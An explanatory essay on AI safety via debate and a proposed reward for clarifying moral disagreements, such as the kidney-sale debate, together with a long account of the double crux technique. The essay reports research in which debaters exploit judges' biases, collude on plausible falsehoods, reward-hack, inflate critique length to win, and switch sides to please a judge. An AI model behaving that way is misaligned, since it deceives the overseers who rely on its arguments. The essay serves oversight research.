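# Rewarding AI debaters for clarifying a moral disagreement instead of winning it

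## What does it mean to reward AI debaters for clarifying a moral disagreement?

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, whose decision sets the reward each system receives. The reward is a numerical score, and training adjusts each system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Normally debaters receive a win reward, which gives the higher score to the debater whose side the judge picks. Someone may eventually be able to check whether the judge picked the right side on a factual question, but nobody can check this on a contested moral question, so the reward then tracks only which debater the judge found persuasive.

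One response is to reward debaters for how much their exchange clarifies the disagreement, whichever side the judge favours. This can be called a "clarification reward", although the literature has no settled term for it. The idea is still a proposal that combines several lines of research.

### The original debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* to address a problem in supervising AI systems. A person can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if the task is too hard to demonstrate, by rating the system's attempts. Neither method works once the system knows much more than the rater. For example, someone who cannot follow a proof thousands of pages long cannot reward a system for getting it right. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding a second, equally capable system for finding the flaws that the person would miss.

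In the debate game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, and each debater is trained to raise its own chance of winning.

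In the paper's example, two debaters answer the question of where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, and only needs to weigh the last one. After training, developers can stop running debates and use a debater's opening answer, hoping that training against a capable opponent has taught the system to open with answers that withstand criticism.

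All of this rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test setting by setting. Their own test used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won on 88.9% of the pictures. That is a large gain, but every picture has a correct label, so these questions are about as clear-cut as questions get. More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate can help a weak judge on code and logic problems, but they do not claim that the result transfers to fuzzier subjects.

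Later set-ups have kept some form of reward for winning. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a version in which the judge reports a confidence level. If the judge is 75% sure that debater A is right, A receives a small positive reward and B a small negative one. Some versions are more combative than the 2018 design, in which Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue for and even agree with each other. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, assign each debater a side, name winning as the primary objective and forbid conceding.

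Debates in the original game follow a single line of argument, which matters a good deal for moral questions. Irving and colleagues did not want debaters to list every consideration that bears on Bali and Alaska. They wanted strong players to go straight to the decisive one, and they thought a debater who switches to a new answer halfway should lose. They noted that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. The design is sensible for someone who wants an answer, but it may leave out what someone needs to understand why two people disagree.

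### Why a moral question is different

For example, people disagree about whether selling a kidney should be allowed. According to the American Kidney Fund (2026), over 97,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney and 11 people die every day while waiting. Payment might persuade more people to donate. But many people find the idea abhorrent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs* sorts their objections into worries about harm to the seller, the loss of altruism, the validity of consent under financial pressure, and exploitation.

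Suppose two AI systems debate this question and the side in favour of sale wins. The experimenters could check the verdict against a label when the debate was about handwritten digits, but this question has no label. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for debate experiments with human judges, explains that developers want debate for questions on which they have no other source of truth, so they cannot measure whether it gave the correct answer. One can accept this without taking a view on whether moral truths exist, because nobody has a set of verified answers either way. The essay leaves open whether some actions are objectively good, and says only that nobody can yet use that sense of "good" as a training target.

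For many moral questions, a panel of well-informed judges probably couldn't stand in for the answer key, because informed people go on disagreeing. The same essay imagines people with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, and still expects them to differ about which actions are good or bad. People can hold such views firmly. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 US residents about legalising payments to kidney donors and found that many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring. If two judges from that sample reached opposite verdicts on the same debate, that wouldn't prove that either had misread it.

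The judge's own values also affect the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, with four language models as debaters and a less capable model as judge. The judge saw each question many times, with different debaters, and chose the same side in about 85% of the repeats. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. But some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so one side may have had the better case every time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the questions have no correct answers against which to measure the judge's accuracy. A language model is also an imperfect stand-in for a human judge.

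Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that it is easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and to doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they wondered whether arguments could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". They left "human experiments that test value judgement" to future work, with fairness and bias as likely places to start. Those are good choices because they offer a partial standard, which the kidney question lacks. Nobody may know whether an employer should call back a given applicant, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds Black or white.

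Training a model to argue better does not guarantee that its moral judgment will improve. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small language model for the quality of its moral arguments, and it became more decisive but no better at judging moral questions.

### What a clarification reward would pay for

Two panels can reach the same verdict even when their members disagree in very different ways. *Press Replay on Ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes ADEPT, a system in which AI personas with fixed moral outlooks act out a committee meeting. The personas debated who should get a ventilator when there are too few. Two panels of six shared four members and differed in the other two. Both voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by prognosis and settles ties by a weighted lottery, but three of the four shared members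 voted differently from one panel to the other. One of them, the intensive-care nurse, switched after a new legal adviser explained the legal consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. The personas are language models playing parts, and they sometimes cited studies that do not exist, so the example is weak evidence about real committees, but it does show how much a verdict alone leaves out. ADEPT is meant to supply "a transparent map of a disagreement", which is close to what a clarification reward would encourage, though ADEPT involves no training and no reward.

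The proposal measures clarification by three criteria: whether the debate identifies the claims the disagreement depends on, whether it separates factual disputes from evaluative ones, and whether it improves the judge's understanding. Suppose Ana opposes a legal market in kidneys and Ben supports one.

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change, or markedly shift, their view on the main question. If two sides disagree about a claim and it is a crux for both, it is a double crux, which is also the name of a conversation technique for finding one. Suppose Ana would accept a market if she came to believe that payment raises the total number of kidneys. Supply is then a crux for her. In the survey by Elias and colleagues, about 18% of respondents were in roughly this position, because they would switch to favouring payment for a large enough gain in transplants.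 Ercolano (2019) reported that Mario Macis described them as people who dislike payment but would accept it if it saved many lives. Supply is not a crux for the many respondents whose answer did not depend on the number of transplants, and a debater who spent the whole exchange on supply figures would tell them nothing they needed.

A crux can also depend on the size of an effect. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* describes an online choice experiment in which the median respondent would support payment by a public agency if it raised the annual kidney supply by six percentage points, but would support private transactions only if they raised it by thirty. So "does payment raise supply?" may be too coarse a question to settle the disagreement. A debater who helped Ana and Ben notice that they were arguing about different buyers, or about different sizes of increase,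 would have earned some of the reward even if neither changed their mind.

Separating the kinds of dispute means telling apart at least the following:

- Does payment raise the total supply of kidneys? This is an empirical dispute. An empirical claim is a claim about how the world is, which evidence could in principle settle. The evidence here was far from settled when RealClearHealth's *Is it Ethical to Purchase Human Organs?* (2016) discussed it: a review of studies on blood supported the hypothesis that financial incentives do not increase supply, kidneys might behave differently, and payment might drive away people who would have donated for nothing.
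- Is selling organs wrong even if everyone gains? This is an evaluative dispute. An evaluative claim is a claim about what is good, bad, right, wrong or more important. If Ana grants that seller, patient and everybody else end up better off, and still holds that a kidney is not the sort of thing one may sell, no further count of transplants will answer her.
- What counts as exploitation? This can be a verbal dispute. Ana may call it exploitation whenever poverty drives a person to sell, while Ben keeps the word for deals that leave the seller worse off. They could agree on how sellers fare, and even on which sales the law should forbid, and go on quarrelling about the word.

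Disagreements don't always sort this cleanly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that values are entangled with many facts about the world, and that people who build machine-learning models cannot cleanly separate the two. A dispute over the word "exploitation" can also rest on a real moral disagreement. A debater could therefore earn credit for a neat but wrong classification.

A credence expresses a person's confidence in a claim as a number from 0 to 1. Ben might have a credence of 0.9 that payment would raise supply, and Ana might have a credence of 0.3. Comparing their credences before and after a debate shows whether the debate changed their views and whether it brought those views closer together.

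The judge's understanding is separate from movement of that kind. Ana might finish the debate as opposed to the market as she began, yet be able to state Ben's reasons in terms he would accept and say what evidence would change her mind. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, already lists teaching the judge among the benefits of debate. In its example, a judge reads a debate about a new cancer treatment and learns how the drug works and what side effects to expect. But that example concerns medical facts, and a gain in moral understanding is harder to test for.

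### Where the parts come from

The debate game comes from the work of Irving and colleagues on supervising capable systems. The idea of a crux comes from a different tradition, and researchers have recently begun to measure cruxes in language models' forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, trace the term to a 2017 text by Sabien. They define a crux as a sub-question that a model answers differently across separate attempts at a problem, and whose answer may have changed the conclusion. *CruxBench* (2026) scores the sub-questions that language models propose by how far their answers shift beliefs in forecasting markets. Both studies deal with events that eventually happen or don't, such as an airline's bankruptcy or the result of a basketball game. Neither covers moral questions, and it is an open question how much of their method would work for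 them, since no event settles a moral question.

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on a clarification reward for moral questions. Early on, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but thought this made the design worse. Because nobody has a definition of honesty in advance, the two systems could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. The game catches errors only because each debater gains by exposing the other's. A clarification reward has the same problem if both debaters share it. Two systems could present some minor factual point as the heart of the kidney dispute, resolve it neatly for Ana and Ben, and both be rewarded.

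## What goes wrong when AI debaters are paid for winning a moral debate?

Rewarding debaters for winning gives each one a reason to expose the other's false claims. This works best when the judge can settle the argument by looking something up or calculating it, which is often not possible in moral arguments.

### How the wish to win can lead to the truth

Irving and colleagues explain the mechanism with the task of counting prime numbers. In a small version of this task, suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The rules make the debater split the claim in two, so it claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. These add up to seven, so the judge has no reason to object yet. But if the total is false, at least one half must be false, and the opponent challenges the count for 8 to 15. The debater splits that claim into one prime from 8 to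 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent challenges the count for 12 to 15. After two more rounds, the debater has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge knows that 15 is 3 times 5, so the opponent wins.

The judge only did a few small sums and checked one number. For the primes below a million, the procedure would take about 20 splits, and the judge would still check only one number. A debater who had said "six" at the start could have split the claim truthfully every time, leaving the opponent no false half to attack. So a debater who expects a good opponent does best by telling the truth.

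*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing in ordinary language. One AI system writes a large change to a computer program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer attacks one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. A judge can look up the version, even if they could never have checked the whole program.

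Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why debate could be powerful. They replace the judge with a fast computer program, H, that answers yes or no. In a debate of two statements about a question q, the first debater can win if some statement x makes H answer yes whatever the reply y (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1). Longer debates add more of these ∃ and ∀ layers. With enough layers and perfect play, H can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. If a single system gave H an answer and supporting evidence, H could settle only the problems in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes.

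### When nobody can find the flaw

The narrowing only works if the honest debater can tell which half of a claim is false. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found, in *Debate update*, that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

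One example uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably tell which, because being able to do so for any X would be enough to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that the argument contains an error they can't locate, and the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest proof.

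Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Their method for building one is to keep adding subclaims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has plenty of false premises to argue from. The judge sees a complicated argument that one side says probably contains no serious error and the other says probably does. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

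In the earlier game, a flaw that nobody could find helped the dishonest side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover's argument is so tangled that neither side understands it, the estimator can give its subclaims low probabilities. The prover loses because it can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

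This protection has a drawback, because the estimator can also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to be true. If each step has a probability of 0.999, the whole argument has a probability of about 0.90, but if each has a probability of 0.99, that falls to about 0.37. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the procedure rejects the claim. They accept this because they would rather have a system that is less useful because it rejects some true claims than one that could be unsafe because it accepts false ones. An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and they have since corrected it.

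The proof applies once both debaters play well, and training may not get them there. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. But they started from a very small language model, with about a billion parameters, so their experiment is weak evidence of how a much more capable model would do.

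### Evidence from questions with known answers

Training debaters to win has worked better in simpler kinds of debate. In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to win debates about long texts against copies of themselves. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The training made judges more accurate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking, which happens when a system learns to exploit mistakes in its scoring instead of doing the task well. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. They trained one model both as a solver, which wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and as a critic, which argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model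 judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of judgments in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

In a run without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because the solver was learning what the judge would accept. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and it stayed near the peak for much longer with the critic. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the solver trained without a critic.

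The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues imposed word limits. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. They also think subjective value judgements are among the tasks that most need methods like debate. But in their comparison run, they could tell that accuracy was falling while the reward rose only because they had an answer key. Someone running the same experiment on moral questions would see the reward rise and have no accuracy figure to compare it with.

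The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. Its experiments collected 507 judgments from non-experts on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected by chance with two options. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

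Human judges can also respond to things other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that arguments designed to exploit judges' biases moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Where a moral debate runs out of things to check

Suppose two AI systems debate the legal market in kidneys that Ana opposes and Ben supports. The side in favour says that a market would save lives without wronging anyone. The opponent replies that it would wrong poor people, who would sell because they need the money, so their consent would not be valid. The side in favour answers that sellers would receive full information about the operation and could change their minds at any time. The opponent grants this but says that a choice is still not free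 if the alternative is losing one's home.

The debate has narrowed, as the theory intends, to the single subclaim that the pressure of poverty makes consent invalid, but the judge can't look that up. The debaters could split it further, for example by asking whether a choice between two bad options can ever be free, or how bad the alternative has to be. Those are evaluative questions too, so however long the debate goes on, it may never reach a claim the judge can check the way they could check whether 15 is prime.

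In practice the judge ends the debate by answering from their own values, so Ana and Ben would probably reach opposite verdicts, and another round might not change that. The theory doesn't account for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a function that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to every question. Ana and Ben would be two different oracles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work, but people disagree about what good input would be on the kidney question.

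Rewarding debaters for winning might still be useful to one judge at a time. A debate might remind Ana of something that she herself thinks is important, as the holiday debate reminded the judge about the passport. Training would then push debaters towards the answer that Ana would accept after hearing the best objections to it. That answer is worth knowing, but Ana's acceptance of it gives Ben no reason to accept the verdict.

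Moral arguments also involve weighing reasons against each other. Irving and colleagues say that debate can handle several considerations perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines them. For example, the number of primes in a range is the sum of the numbers in its two halves. They are unsure about other cases. In a debate about organ sales, extra transplants and the exploitation of sellers have no agreed common unit, so a judge can accept every claim about both and still not know which matters more.

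Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Suppose the side in favour of a kidney market exaggerates how many extra kidneys the market would provide, and the opponent proves it. The opponent wins, even if Ana's objection was about consent and the debate never reached it. Rewarding wins therefore encourages debaters to attack where they are most likely to convince the judge, which may not be where the disagreement lies.

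Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all judges believe that poverty makes consent invalid, the other half don't, and the estimator can't tell which kind of judge will decide. Its best forecast is then 0.5, which it would also give to a factual claim that everyone was completely unsure about. Readers therefore can't tell from the forecast whether people are confident but divided or all unsure.

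Some problems with wording are easier to deal with. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. This could stop a debater from using "exploitation" in one sense against Ana and another against Ben. They would still have to decide whether exploitation in either sense is a good enough reason to ban sales.

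### What happened in debates on subjective questions

Carro and colleagues studied how existing models debate subjective questions when told to win, but did not train any debaters. They started with 250 scenarios from two collections of mainly moral dilemmas and 50 contentious questions of opinion. In one scenario, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam that the student badly needs to pass, and must decide whether to ignore it.

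The four debater models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions. This ensured that the views were stable, but it probably also removed many of the closest dilemmas, where models are most likely to change their answers.

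Next, they told a model to persuade a judge, described the judge's character, and let the model choose which side to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with the model's prior view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned character and had instructions to be objective. Each debater made three statements of about 200 words.

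The models often abandoned their prior view and chose the side that seemed likely to please the judge. They rarely did this when they had no description of the judge. They had been told to win, so this doesn't show that they would do the same without that instruction. But rewarding wins would train them toward the same goal. On a factual question, a debater who defends a false answer to please the judge risks an opponent proving it wrong. That risk is much smaller when the dispute is over values.

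When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The last speaker can make points that nobody has a chance to answer. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides submitted their statements at the same time, which removes this advantage. In that format, o3 won over 70% of its debates, even though each model argued both sides of every question.

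A study can detect problems like these without knowing the right answers. If swapping the speakers or replacing one debater with a more skilful one changes the verdict, the verdict depends on something other than which answer is better. But without right answers, nobody can tell whether a model that switched sides to please the judge moved towards a better answer or a worse one. A judge whose verdicts stay the same when the debaters are swapped or replaced could also be wrong every time.

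The lack of an answer key makes another finding hard to interpret. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior views. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, since a model arguing against its own view is, in a sense, lying. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, in which case a model defending its own view was also defending the judge's. The judge usually picked the same side whichever debater defended it, which fits this explanation.

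Finally, Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had made on opposite sides of a question. It tended to prefer the argument that went against the debater's prior view, and rated it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Its instructions defined relevance as how much an argument contributes to a high-quality understanding of the topic, which is close to what a clarification reward would be based on. So the debaters won more often with the arguments that scored lower on this measure. These ratings come from a single model, which may have its own biases and judged the arguments outside their debates, but they suggest that the arguments that win a moral debate may not be the ones that best help someone understand it.

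## What is a crux, and how do people look for one?

To clarify a moral disagreement, a debater has to find the claims that each side's view depends on. Some people already do this with the double crux technique, which shows what the search involves and how it can go wrong even without AI systems or rewards.

### The double crux technique

Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux in the 2010s. Duncan Sabien, then one of the instructors, wrote the standard account, *Double Crux*. He wanted to fix a familiar problem with arguing to win, which gives people a reason to hide what their beliefs rest on so that their opponent doesn't know where to attack. Sabien writes that someone might bury their real reason in a list of eleven and hope the other person wastes time on the other ten. But each person knows their own reasons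 better than their opponent does, so both would save a lot of effort by telling each other which reasons matter.

The online forum LessWrong gives an example of a crux. Two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake, because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't. Each would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so they can stop arguing about safety and check whether there are any.

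Ideally a double crux is also more concrete than the original question and easier to check. If it isn't, the pair can treat it as the new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it.

Sabien says the pair have won when they agree on if-then statements, such as "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if not, not". They don't have to settle the double crux itself, which here is whether uniforms prevent bullying, so both can leave with the opinion they came with. A clarification reward would reward AI debaters for roughly this kind of agreement.

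CFAR lists four preconditions. Both people must be able to think they might be wrong, assume the other is arguing in good faith, be curious about the truth, and believe that almost any well-defined question has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it. The last precondition is awkward for moral questions, since some people who disagree about kidney sales don't believe there is a correct answer, and they shouldn't have to settle that before using the technique. The steps can still work without this precondition, because Ana can say what would change her mind whether or not she thinks a correct answer exists.

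Sabien also makes a related but more troublesome assumption, that two moral, intelligent people who disagree must have different underlying beliefs. They might instead have the same beliefs about the world and care about different things. CFAR's advice makes people less likely to notice this, because it tells them to talk about what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. The advice is sensible for finding a claim to check, but it could lead Ana and Ben to a factual question that has little to do with why they disagree.

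The procedure in CFAR's handbook has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence rather than a flat contradiction.
2. Make it concrete, by defining terms and choosing a specific case.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own, and they compare the lists.
4. Test the shared crux, by imagining that the answer has come in and noticing any hesitation about changing one's mind.
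5. Repeat the process on the crux itself.

### Ana and Ben look for a crux

In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, who has taught the technique at CFAR, breaks the third step into four moves for a facilitator. The facilitator checks that they have understood one person's reason, then asks whether it is a crux for that person, whether the other person disagrees with it, and whether it is a crux for the other person too. The kidney dispute might go like this.

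Ana and Ben start with the question "Should people be allowed to sell their kidneys?" The facilitator asks for a specific case, and they choose a public agency that would pay every donor a fixed sum. Ben supports the scheme and Ana opposes it.

"Why are you against paying kidney donors?" the facilitator asks Ana. She says payment would put off the people who now donate for nothing. "So you think we wouldn't end up with more kidneys?" Ana says yes. "Suppose you found out that we'd get a fifth more. Would you accept the payments then?" Ana thinks about it and says she probably would.

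The facilitator asks Ben whether he expects payment to bring in more kidneys, and he does. "And if you found out that it wouldn't?" "Then I'd be against it too," says Ben, "because there'd be no point in paying."

This looks like a double crux, so the facilitator moves on to the fourth step and asks them to imagine reading a report on the scheme five years later. Ana imagines that transplants are up by a fifth and that most of the sellers were behind on their rent. "I'd still be against it," she says. "I'd also need to know that people weren't selling because they had no other way out." Ben says he would change his mind too if people were selling for that reason, but he doesn't think many sellers would be that desperate.

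Ana's first answer was honest but incomplete, and she noticed this only when she imagined the result in detail. They now agree that the payments are acceptable if they increase supply and the sellers have other options, and not otherwise. They disagree about whether either condition would hold.

But they no longer have a double crux. Ben's support needs both conditions, so he would change his mind if he learned that either one fails. Each condition is a single crux for him. Ana thinks that both conditions fail, and either failure is enough for her to oppose the payments. Convincing her about only supply or only the sellers would not change her mind, but convincing her about both would. The two claims are a joint crux for her, meaning a set of claims that would change her view only in combination.

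This will happen whenever two people agree that a policy must meet several conditions and one of them thinks it fails more than one. If a search counted as successful only when it found a single shared claim, Ana and Ben would have failed, even though they now understand their disagreement very well.

Reasons can combine in other ways. *training regime day 9 double crux*, a blog post teaching the technique, describes someone who believes a claim because two historians made it, but wouldn't have trusted either one alone. That person is in Ben's position, because discrediting either historian would be enough to change their mind. CFAR mentions people who have about eight reasons, any five of which would be sufficient. Someone with eight such reasons would keep their view after losing three and change it after losing a fourth.

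Real conversations are slower than this one. Tyre usually sets aside at least four hours, and spends most of that time dealing with people's defensiveness and translating what one person says into terms the other can use. Some people also refuse the hypothetical question. When asked what they would think if payment didn't increase supply, they say it would. A commenter on Tyre's post thinks this is the normal reaction when a belief is important to someone. Tyre thinks skilled facilitators can often overcome it, but accepts that this is harder in public, where admitting that a claim would matter if true can sound like endorsing it.

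Another commenter describes a double crux that turned out to be useless. He and his partner disagreed about whether advertising does more harm than good, and found that their crux was how bad its harmful effects are. Changing their minds about that would have changed their minds about advertising, but only because it was nearly the same question. Ana and Ben could make the same mistake by agreeing that everything depends on whether the harms of a market outweigh its benefits. So a crux that passes the test is useful only if people learn something about their disagreement by finding it.

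### When a view rests on many considerations

The main objection to double crux is that careful people rarely have cruxes. A critic on LessWrong argued that carefully formed views on difficult questions usually rest on many reasons, none of which is decisive. For example, someone may doubt that God exists partly because there is so much suffering in the world. If an argument persuaded them that suffering is compatible with God's existence, they would probably still doubt it, but a little less. If single cruxes are rare, it must be even rarer for two people to share one.

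The critic also derived a test from the strict definition, under which losing a crux always means giving up the view. Ana has a credence of 0.3 that payment would increase the supply of kidneys, and so 0.7 that it wouldn't. If supply were strictly a crux for her, she would drop the ban in every situation where payment increases supply. The ban could then be right only in situations where it doesn't, so her confidence that payment should stay illegal couldn't be higher than 0.7. A confidence of 0.9, for example, would be inconsistent with supply being a strict crux.

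Ana gives a probability of 0.3 to payment increasing supply, so the situations in which it doesn't can account for at most 0.7 of her 0.9 confidence in the ban. At least 0.2 must come from situations in which payment increases supply and the ban is still right. If she learned that payment does increase supply, her confidence in the ban should therefore be at least 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. She may have called supply her crux, but by her own numbers, learning this would at most make her less sure of the ban.

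The critic offered to bet that over a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this test. The test would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have published a result.

The critic suggested instead copying good philosophers, who each say which considerations influence them most, rank these by how much their view would move and how likely they are to change their minds, and discuss them in that order. They don't expect any one consideration to settle the matter. The critic also worried that looking for a single crux could make people reason worse, by leading them to think a question depends on one thing when it depends on several.

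Defenders of the technique replied that a double crux is a bonus. If Ana can say what would change her mind, Ben learns which arguments are worth making, even if his own view depends on something else. They also argued that a long list of considerations can depend on one shared assumption. For example, someone may have many independent reasons to believe that a falling object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they learned they were standing on the moon, they would drop the belief without doubting any of those reasons. A moral view might also depend on one assumption, such as that a person's body belongs to them in the way that their property does.

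The most useful reply was that cruxes can be a matter of degree. If someone is 90% confident in a view, a claim that would lower their confidence to 60% is less of a crux than one that would lower it to 10%, but more of a crux than one that would lower it to 85%. *training regime day 9 double crux*, the blog post on the two historians, already allows for this, since it requires only that a crux change someone's view "substantially".

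The yes-or-no definition needs a threshold at which a person counts as having changed their mind, and any threshold gives odd results. If the threshold is 50%, a claim that would move Ana's confidence from 51% to 49% is a crux, but one that would move it from 90% to 55% is not, even though the second changes her confidence far more. A graded definition avoids this by measuring how far a claim would move her confidence. It also works for views that rest on many considerations, because some will move her further than others even if none is decisive.

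The critic replied that a graded crux is just an important consideration and doesn't need a new name. That is a fair complaint about jargon, but it isn't a reason to avoid using the idea in a reward. The reward's designer needs to compare the claims that debaters propose, and can do so by measuring numerically how far each claim would change someone's view.

### Whether double crux works

Most of the evidence for double crux comes from the people who teach it. According to *training regime day 9 double crux*, CFAR's instructors reported that they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. Sabien writes that the approach "has yet to receive formal study".

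At workshops, CFAR's instructors asked pairs of participants to find a disagreement and spend about 20 minutes on it, with staff nearby to help. Of 124 people, 49% said afterwards that they had found a double crux. Participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and the average was only slightly higher among those who found a double crux (8.1) than among those who didn't (7.6). These people had chosen to attend, were rating their own conversations, and had nothing to compare them with.

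At one workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half the participants while Sabien discussed the principles of good disagreement with the other half. The double crux group did better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But Sabien noted that his group hadn't been told to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and that this alone could explain the result.

*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* sets out a plan for a proper test of double crux. Participants would give credences for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researcher would pair people who disagree. Some pairs would talk without instructions, some would get general advice about being cooperative and asking questions, and some would complete a short course in double crux. The advice group is included because double crux might work only by putting people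 in a cooperative mood. Afterwards everyone would give their credences again and earn money for accuracy.

The plan measures how much each person learned from the conversation and how much closer their credences became. For example, someone whose credence in the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has gained two bits of evidence, because their odds have quadrupled from 1:4 to 1:1. Only the measure of convergence would carry over to a moral question, because the measure of learning needs a known answer. But convergence by itself is a poor measure of success, since Ana might move towards Ben only because he is more forceful.

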